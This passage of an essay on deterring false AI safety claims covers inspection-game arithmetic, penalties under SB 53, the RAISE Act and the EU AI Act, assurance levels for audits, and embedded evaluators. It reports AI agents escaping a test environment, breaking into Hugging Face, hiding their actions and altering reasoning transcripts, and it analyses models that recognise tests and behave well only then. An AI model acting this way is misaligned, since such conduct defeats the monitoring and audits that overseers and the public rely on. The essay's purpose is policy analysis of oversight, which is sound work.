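| Change | Claims audited | False claims per 100 | Exposed | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (fine of 120) | 80% | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Fine raised to 320 | 40% | 20 | 4 | 16 |
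| Detection rate raised to 0.8 | 50% | 12.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Cost of an audit halved | 80% | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Raising the fine halves the number of audits and leaves the number of lies unchanged, so more false claims go undetected. George Tsebelis made the general argument in *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime* (1990). In this game, lawmakers who want fewer lies should make audits cheaper or more accurate, or give auditors more reason to find faults.

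For simplicity, the game holds the gain from lying at 80. If investors knew that a fifth of claims were false, they would value a developer that made the claim at 84 instead of 100, and a successful lie would gain it 64. With the lower fine, the auditor would then check 70% of claims instead of 80%, but the share of false claims would still be 20%.

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), Agarwal, Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in a game between two AI models. A solver answers a question, and an auditor decides whether to send the answer for a fuller check. The researchers set the rewards each model receives in training. In equilibrium, the share of bad answers depends on the auditor's rewards and costs but not on the solver's penalty, and a heavier penalty only makes the auditor check less.

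Their formula also includes a cost to the auditor for a false alarm, which is a challenge to a good answer. If a catch is worth 10 to the auditor and a check costs 1, then 10% of answers are bad when false alarms cost nothing. If each false alarm costs 2, the share rises to 25%. The same reasoning suggests that an auditor who would lose business by questioning an honest developer will tolerate more false claims.

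Agarwal and colleagues did not expect their two models to settle at this equilibrium, since each keeps adjusting to the other. They added a controller that repeatedly changes the rewards to produce the outcomes a human overseer wants. In tests on programming problems with a small language model, this reduced hallucinations (confident wrong answers) by up to 52% compared with the best alternatives they tried. The result is about training models, so it is not direct evidence about companies, but it suggests that keeping an auditor motivated matters as much as punishing errors.

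### When a higher fine does help

The paradox holds only if the fine is high enough to make lying unprofitable when the auditor checks every claim. With a detection rate of 0.5, a fine below 80 is too low, so all careless developers lie. In the running example, they make up 60% of developers. Raising the fine from 10 to 70 therefore has no effect on lying, but raising it from 70 to 120 reduces false claims from 60% to 20%. Increases beyond 120 do not reduce lying further.

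It also disappears if the auditor benefits from the fine. Suppose the auditor receives a twentieth of any fine in addition to its usual 10 for a catch. The share of false claims would fall from 20% to 12.5% at a fine of 120, and to about 8% at a fine of 320. But an auditor that earns money from fines may find faults that are not there.

The most useful exception is an auditor that can commit in advance to an audit rate. If it commits to auditing slightly more than 80% of claims, whatever it expects to find, careless developers no longer gain by lying, and false claims disappear. A fine of 320 achieves the same result with half as many audits.

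Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove a broader version of this in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*. In their model, applicants report something about themselves to receive a payment, and may misreport it, as when someone applying for benefits understates their savings. An authority announces how often it will audit each kind of report, and the applicants respond with whichever equilibrium is worst for the authority. Even under this pessimistic assumption, heavier penalties or cheaper audits never leave the authority worse off.

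The model also implies that, for the same loss on exposure, auditors should check claims more often when a lie would bring a larger payment. If audits always expose lies, a liar can expect to gain nothing when the audit frequency equals the payment from the lie divided by the total loss on exposure. If that loss is 200, the auditor must check a claim worth 80 to a liar 40% of the time and a claim worth 20 only 10% of the time. In practice the auditor should check slightly more often than this, because a developer that does equally well by lying or telling the truth might still lie.

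Das and colleagues found that an authority gains nothing by waiting to see the pattern of reports before deciding how often to audit. That result assumes many applicants, none of whom can affect the overall pattern alone. Leading AI developers are few, so each might change its claims to influence whom the auditor checks next.

A commitment to keep auditing is hard to sustain because audits that deter all lying find nothing and so look wasteful. After years without a finding, whoever pays for the audits will be tempted to cut them. A legal duty to audit, or a contract paid several years ahead, makes cutting them harder.

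### Choosing claims by lottery

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a lottery to decide which safety claims outsiders verify. Claims would be sorted into four tiers by their stakes. The lottery would cover the top two: claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures, and claims used to justify a deployment or a governance decision. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold would presumably belong in the highest tier.

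A fixed share of these claims would have to undergo independent reproduction or a deliberate attempt to refute them. Conferences, journals and funders would commit to the share beforehand. A random draw would pick the claims, so neither the developer nor the auditor could steer the checks towards easy cases. Navaie also wants random spot-checks of whether published code and data match what researchers promised. Researchers would publish a digital fingerprint of each file so that nobody could quietly replace it before the check.

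Independent verification seems to be rare. In Navaie's pilot review of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. Navaie scored the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

The lottery supplies the commitment missing from the inspection game, but a penalty is still needed. If the draw picks one claim in five and the detection rate is 0.5, a liar has a one in ten chance of exposure. The fine would then have to be nine times the gain from the lie, or 720 in the running example. If the draw picked half the claims, a fine of 240 would be enough. Navaie relies mainly on reputation and on access to publication and grants instead of fines, and it is unclear whether these would impose a loss that large on a company worth a trillion dollars or more.

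Lotteries work better against developers that lie habitually. A developer that makes ten false claims under the one-in-five draw has about a 65% chance of being caught in at least one. If outsiders then stop believing its other claims, the loss could be much larger than the gain from any single lie.

Navaie argues that the lottery stops a developer from avoiding checks by placing its strongest claims in a lower tier. This seems to depend on who assigns the tiers. The lottery covers only the upper two, so a developer that classified its own claims could still avoid it by labelling an important claim exploratory. The scheme is untested, and Navaie suggests trying it with one journal, funder or laboratory and comparing the results with a group that keeps the existing rules.

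### What the law can fine

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the largest models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they do. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption protects a developer that makes an honest mistake, but the state may have to examine what the developer knew.

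The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect them. The section applies only to developers above the revenue threshold, so smaller developers are banned from making false statements but do not face this fine. It does not specify whether the same false statement in ten documents would count as one violation or ten.

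An earlier version of the bill had a maximum fine of $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. A draft that the Assembly considered would also have required outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the new auditing profession time to grow. The final law doesn't require an audit, but developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risks and summarise how far such evaluators were involved with each new model.

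New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for false statements and breaches of a developer's own framework (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). The original amounts were $10 million and $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The New York Law Journal called the stakes modest.

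Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can impose much larger fines on providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone was $33.2 billion, which would put its maximum fine at about $1 billion. The grounds for a fine include giving incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. They do not generally cover misleading the public about safety, so a false statement in a blog post might not qualify unless the developer repeated it to the Commission.

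The table applies the deterrence condition to these maximum fines. It shows the largest gain each fine could deter, assuming that a developer loses the gain if exposed and expects only one fine.

| Law | Maximum fine | Gain deterred if half of lies are exposed | Gain deterred if a tenth are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | $0.11 million |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $3 million | $0.33 million |
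| EU AI Act, for Anthropic | About $1 billion | About $1 billion | About $110 million |

Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Nobody has measured what a false safety claim is worth to a developer, but one that helped to win a large contract could easily bring in more than $1 million. If a lie was worth $100 million, California's fine would deter it only if the state exposed at least 99% of such lies. American fines are still so low that raising them could matter, so the paradox of penalties is a poor argument against doing so. The increase would have to be large, since a return to $10 million would also fall well short of $100 million.

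Besides the $1 million fine, a finding against a developer would damage its reputation and could lead to other lawsuits. Those losses may deter developers more than the fine does, but SB 53 contributes less to them if nobody investigates.

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits from 2028. This solves the commitment problem, because the auditor has to come even when it expects to find nothing. But an annual visit is easy to prepare for unless the auditors examine old records. Developers also release several models between visits, so a false claim made just after an audit could bring in customers for most of a year before anyone checks it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposed the AI Assurance Levels, envisages auditors at the third level working with a developer for several years and detecting violations quickly enough to prevent significant harm.

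In states without such a duty, developers' own frameworks could in principle create one, because SB 53 makes the frameworks enforceable, but few commit developers to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on their commitments to internal audit. Microsoft came first with 50%, Anthropic scored 25%, and seven developers, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero. The scores cover written commitments, so a developer that scored zero may still carry out internal audits, but outsiders cannot use SB 53 to insist on an audit that its framework does not mention.

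### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI rated a high cybersecurity risk. Under the company's framework, that rating called for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

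OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the system card published with the model. Its tests and its internal safety advisers had found no long-range autonomy. The company also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests.

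The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led benchmarks for completing long tasks unaided. It also thought OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another AI policy advocacy group, did not find the rule ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets", because the law lets developers write their own plans.

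The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no finding or fine under SB 53 appears to have followed. The lack of a public result does not clear OpenAI or suggest that the office accepted the complaint.

An audit would have done little to resolve this dispute. OpenAI had published both the risk rating and its reason for not applying the safeguards, so outsiders could already see what it had done. The disagreement was about what the framework required. A developer can make exposure less likely by writing vague rules for itself. The good-faith exemption may not help it here, because it covers false statements, not failures to follow the framework. SB 53 does let a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

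### Whether regulators are investigating safety claims

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, but does not mention SB 53.

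In the lawsuit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping from the test environment (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He calls its safety promises deceptive and wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer had identified, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident.

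A court has yet to rule on these allegations. If Bonta wins, the order to give up profits could matter more than any fine under SB 53, because it would take away some of the gain that a developer might otherwise keep. The amount would be hard to calculate, though, since OpenAI would have sold many of the same products without the disputed assurances.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed a wider inquiry on 30 September. A senior official told ABC News that it concerned possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies and harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). A false safety claim could be a deceptive act, but an unsafe product could harm consumers without any false claim. The agency had not said whether it had found any violations, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic,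 OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

The documents the FTC demanded suggest that safety claims are part of its inquiry. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported the subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the agency then confirmed them to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The subpoenas covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators could use these documents to compare what the companies knew with what they told customers. The FTC has not named any claim it suspects is false.

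On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the agency had taken no formal action against either company by early November. The inquiry also covers METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents, so the agency may examine the evaluators' work as well as the developers' statements.

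The FTC's general powers usually do not allow it to fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally obtains an order to stop, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. In the deterrence condition, *f* may therefore be close to zero for the first lie and much larger for later ones.

The FTC's inquiry and California's lawsuit both followed incidents that had already become public. If investigators look only after an incident, the probability of a check depends on how often something goes visibly wrong. Suppose that such an incident follows a false claim about safeguards 5% of the time, and that the investigation then exposes the lie half the time. To deter a lie worth 80, the fine would have to be 3,120, or 39 times the gain. Random audits could catch the same lie before anyone was hurt, and could deter it with a much smaller fine.

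## What an audit of a frontier developer can examine

Random audits deter lies only if auditors can recognise a lie. The earlier examples used invented detection rates of 0.5 and 0.8, and nobody has measured the real rate for an AI developer. That rate must depend heavily on what the developer lets the auditor see and how much of the developer's own account the auditor has to accept.

A developer that says outsiders have checked its model could mean several things. An evaluation tests a model, for example by trying to get it to write working attack code. An audit checks whether the developer's claims are true, using records, systems and staff that outsiders cannot normally reach. Certification is a verdict that a developer or a system meets a set standard. A model can do well in an evaluation even if the developer never ran the monitoring it advertised, which only an audit would reveal. Certification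 has to wait until somebody writes a standard, and there was none even for what a rigorous audit involves in September 2026, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

METR said it was not acting as an auditor in its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it worked under non-disclosure agreements and was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. No one formally expected its results to affect whether the companies released the models.

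### Auditing the whole company

The most detailed proposal for real audits is *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and more than 40 co-authors. Some of them work for METR and Apollo Research, which would probably carry out such audits, so they have relevant experience but also a stake in the proposal.

The proposal covers four categories of risk. The first two, deliberate misuse of a model and unintended model behavior, also appear in developers' own policies. The third is information security failures, such as the theft of model weights or users' data. The fourth is harm that arises from people's relationships with AI systems, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out this last category. Brundage and his co-authors compared their list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The only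 incidents not covered by the list involved systems outside the proposal's scope, such as self-driving cars, or did not cause very significant harm. The proposal deliberately excludes slow effects on society as a whole, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, since these are hard to trace to one company's actions.

They also argue that the auditor should examine the company, not just a model. An auditor can assess a model correctly but still misjudge the developer's overall risk, which they call an abstraction error. For example, the product on sale may be well controlled while staff use an internal version with broader permissions. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of a program that carries out a long chain of actions. Customers may have to log in through a secure interface while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server,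 and a thief who took the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards.

Auditors would examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of how a company uses its chips can reveal a large undisclosed training run. If the company cannot account for its computing power, it either does not fully understand its own activities or is hiding some of them. Governance includes who can approve a release and whether staff feel able to object. Understanding it also helps auditors decide how far to trust a document, because somebody under pressure to meet a launch date may have written it.

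### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels grade audits by how much the auditor checks directly. An auditor at the lowest level mostly relies on what the company says, while one at the highest assumes the company may be trying to cheat.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Nearly all of the company's statements | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps in the paperwork |
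| 2 (moderate) | Months | Some access to the model's internals; samples of logs; unredacted safety arguments; interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set |
| 3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions; internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs |
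| 4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the chips and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Readers could infer little from this about other models or about how the company behaves when the auditor is not there.

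A level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's internal tests, reads the records of its decisions and asks staff whether they follow the written procedures. The auditor also takes a statistical signature of the model to confirm that customers get the same model. These checks should catch a developer that has cut corners and left traces, but probably not one that has organised a cover-up.

At level 3, the auditor can examine anything and sees major decisions as the company makes them. Someone other than the company has to pay the auditor. Level 4 borrows from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. Several teams working independently of one another would check the same facts, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer bounties to staff who report hidden computing power. Brundage and his co-authors think China and the United States might need audits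 like this to verify an agreement on AI.

They called level 1 the peak of current practice at the end of 2025, when most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They thought level 2 would be possible in early to mid-2026 if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets during an audit. With quick investment, level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. Their cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, about $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. These sums are small for a company with Anthropic's revenue, so a shortage of skilled auditors and the company's secrecy are probably larger obstacles.

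The levels matter for deterrence because a developer that lies on purpose will also prepare for the audit. As an invented example, suppose a level 1 audit exposes one in ten deliberate lies and a level 3 audit exposes nine in ten. If every claim were audited, deterring a lie worth 80 would take a fine of 720 at level 1 and about 9 at level 3. If every careless developer lies and no honest one fails, a clean level 1 audit should raise the probability outsiders assign to a developer being careful from 0.4 to 0.43, and a clean level 3 audit should raise it to 0.87. A careless developer would have little reason to refuse a level 1 audit, so agreeing to one is also a weak signal.

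### Which level suits which claim

Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold is about what the model can do. A level 1 auditor could turn off the safety filters and ask biologists to try the model, but would miss abilities that only appear with skilled prompting. A level 2 auditor could repeat Anthropic's trials and look inside the model for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. But more access would not settle what counts as replacing a scarce expert.

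Checking claims about internal practice requires at least a level 2 audit. A level 1 auditor checking Anthropic's figure for how often its models work around safety controls can read the monitoring policy and little else. A level 2 auditor can sample logs, see how many problems the monitor missed, and ask the people who run it whether they ever switch it off. But if some teams use models on an unmonitored system that doesn't appear in the sample, only a level 3 auditor could expect to find out.

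Promises vary more in how easily they can be checked. A level 2 auditor can confirm that a company completed its promised tests before a particular release. Anybody can see whether Anthropic's pause on general releases holds, but Amodei also said that the company would pace its training, which outsiders can't see. An auditor would need a full account of the company's computing power to rule out a hidden training run. That requires a level 3 audit, or level 4 if the company has a strong reason to cheat. Even then, it may be impossible to tell whether a company has kept a promise that depends on a threshold, as METR's wide range of estimates for the speed-up at Anthropic suggests.

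### Testing the wrong system

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, when only the developer's staff and its other AI systems use the model. It adds that pre-release tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stood to gain from this argument because it sells evaluation services and was preparing to work inside developers, but the incidents of 2026 support the argument.

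OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off in the test from which its agents escaped. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during testing, without the safety monitoring used on the public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that the tests developers publish may not have represented how they actually use their models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). This difference can arise without either company lying, and an auditor who confirmed every safeguard on a public version would have reported accurately on a different system from the one involved in the incident.

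A company could also create the difference on purpose. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. The statistical signature at level 2 defends against an AI developer that gives auditors one model and customers another, but it would not help if the model itself behaved differently during a test.

### Systems that recognise a test

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to show how much a test result depends on the information the tested system has. In its example, a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a coding assistant is misaligned and would insert security flaws into its code. The company runs 1,000 tests and will use the assistant for 10,000 tasks only if it finds no flaws.

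Suppose that a misaligned assistant inserts a flaw 1% of the time, whether or not it faces a test. It would almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000 tests, so a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. In the table, the only change is that a misaligned assistant recognises some of the tests and always behaves well in those.

| Tests it recognises | Chance that it passes all 1,000 | Probability of misalignment after a clean result |
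|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 37% | 27% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

If a misaligned assistant recognises every test, it passes as reliably as an aligned one, so the company cannot tell from the results whether the assistant is aligned, however many tests it runs. This is pooling among AI systems instead of developers.

Making the tests indistinguishable from real work helps a good deal but does not fully restore confidence, because the assistant may still choose how often to misbehave. If it behaves as though it wanted to get as many flaws as possible into use, it would insert a flaw in about one task in 1,000. It would then pass all the tests 37% of the time, and a clean result would leave the probability of misalignment at 27%. But it would insert only about ten flaws in the 10,000 tasks, whereas an assistant that recognised every test could insert one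 in each.

Kovařík and colleagues stress that all of this requires only that an AI system behave as if it were reasoning strategically, not that it have desires or consciousness. They also call their models basic illustrations, and nobody knows how often a current model would misbehave or how reliably it recognises tests. There is some evidence that models notice who is asking. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the identity of the user. When the user was an employee of an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically, although the average effect was small. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer ones no longer do.

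Krywko also spoke to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when nothing indicates that it is being watched. Steinhardt was not convinced, because samples of past behaviour do not let auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors can at least use them to check whether the model behaved as well in ordinary use as it did in the tests.

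### How quickly findings expire

A developer can change a system's behaviour without replacing the model, for instance by giving it a new tool, relaxing a filter or sending some requests to a cheaper version. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and his co-authors want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. They propose occasional thorough reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, automated monitoring of systems that change every day, and an extra review after a new release or a serious incident.

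A certificate that doesn't specify when it stops being valid could be worse than none, since customers would continue to trust it after the evidence behind it no longer applied. But if every small update cancelled a certificate, developers would spend much of their time without one. Auditors would have to decide which changes should cancel a certificate, and no one has much experience of that yet.

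### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviews of developers' risk reports are the closest thing to regular audits so far. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that a model might sabotage people's work. Anthropic showed METR some unredacted internal documents, answered questions in writing and let it interview key employees. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts this review among the first level 1 audits. For a February 2026 report, METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

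The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), went further because it was part of eleven weeks of work by METR on the speed of Anthropic's research. It drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

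That partial disagreement is useful evidence, because a reviewer who merely repeated the company's conclusions would have had no reason to publish it. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, and METR could only say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the review's findings depended heavily on what was missing. In the accompanying assessment of research speed, METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell roughly where the gaps are. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

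Anthropic also controlled some of what METR itself learned. It gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models under code names different from the ones its own staff used, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The work looks closer to level 2 than level 1 in length and access, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, which limited how far it could repeat Anthropic's measurements instead of relying on them. METR also focused on one question, whereas a level 2 audit would look at the company's practices more broadly.

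The review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date of the models it covered. Anthropic had released at least two new models in the meantime, and five days after the review, it announced that it had met the threshold for faster AI research. A careful assessment of the situation in July was still useful, but a customer choosing a model in November needed a more recent assessment.

### Investigating an incident

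After a known incident, an investigator can examine why it happened. In August 2026, METR and the research group Redwood Research published their findings on how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face. METR then began to investigate the incidents at Anthropic as well, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. For such investigations, METR proposes to read transcripts of what the agents did, interview employees and study whether something in the models' training encouraged the behaviour.

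The records can be poor evidence even if the company hands them all over. Sam Manning, Chan's colleague at GovAI, said that the OpenAI agents had tried to hide what they had done and alter the transcripts of their reasoning. OpenAI's own report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what they were doing. Gioino reported that Chan also called the AI tools investigators used to go through the records "super, super unreliable". Brundage and his co-authors reserve tamper-evident records for level 4, where the purpose is to catch a deceptive company. The incident is a reason to want them at lower levels too, because an honest company may unknowingly give the auditor records that its own models have tampered with.

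Agreeing to an investigation after a public incident is also weaker evidence about a developer than agreeing to one beforehand, because refusing at that point would look like an admission.

### What became of the embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI developers let outside evaluators work inside their offices. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could remove sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding because it disliked it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent outside auditors or evaluators.

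The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and considered having employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened.

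A week later Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic told its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. The company wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

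METR is the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the three tiers of access that Anthropic has created. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. A headline that "outside evaluators" have examined a model could therefore refer to very different checks. The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic, which raises questions about its independence.

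OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November. Apollo Research would look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR would examine misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and test its monitoring. Transluce would look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, would mainly advise OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of all four but thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work.

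Apollo published the terms of its agreement, which can be set beside METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools broadly comparable to those of the company's risk teams | Selected models, training data, records and monitoring systems |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk as they would to colleagues | OpenAI approves staff in advance; Apollo must involve the company before talking in substance to others who approach it |
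| Publication | Needs no approval | Two reports; anything learned from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| What the company can remove | Limited categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Both evaluators can tell readers about redactions. Apollo can also disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A disclosed refusal would be evidence, as silence is in the unravelling argument, but weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI might be protecting a trade secret.

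Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews mattered because employees tell auditors what they have missed. Chiodo had similarly argued in September that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask can get no more done than one with no documents. OpenAI answered that this sort of work had no standards yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other staff.

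Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, though he thought it might satisfy the weaker White House accord. The restrictions also keep the programme well below level 3, which calls for interviews with all relevant staff and continuous access to internal messages about safety. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closer, but it provides a few months of access for six people, while level 3 requires a multi-year examination of every system.

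Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. One advantage of this narrower design is that readers will know exactly what Apollo set out to check. At OpenAI, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not elicit this behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. An outsider with enough access to the model could test the second claim, but checking the first and third requires the company's records. The fourth matters to the other three because Apollo could hardly trust a clean record if the models could hide their reasoning. If Apollo began when OpenAI announced the programme, its four months will end in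 mid-March 2027, and by then OpenAI will probably have replaced some of the models Apollo examined.

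## Whether the auditor can and will report faults

An auditor with full access to a developer may report no faults because the developer is careful, because the auditor is protecting a client, or because the auditor lacked the staff to look properly. Outsiders see the same result in each case, so how much they can learn from it depends on what they know about the auditor's incentives and capacity.

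In many industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 10 a year from a client, and would lose that client for five years by writing a damaging report. Honesty then costs the auditor 50. If being exposed for a false report would cost it a licence worth 400, it gains by hiding the fault if the chance of exposure is below 12.5%.

Reports can become lenient without bribery. If auditors sincerely disagree about how to test a claim and developers can choose their auditor, the auditors with the least demanding methods will get most of the work.

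An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the developer for access. METR could not repeat its unpaid assessment of Anthropic's research speed without the company's consent. But METR disagreed publicly with part of Anthropic's risk report, so dependence on access does not always stop an evaluator from criticizing the developer.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

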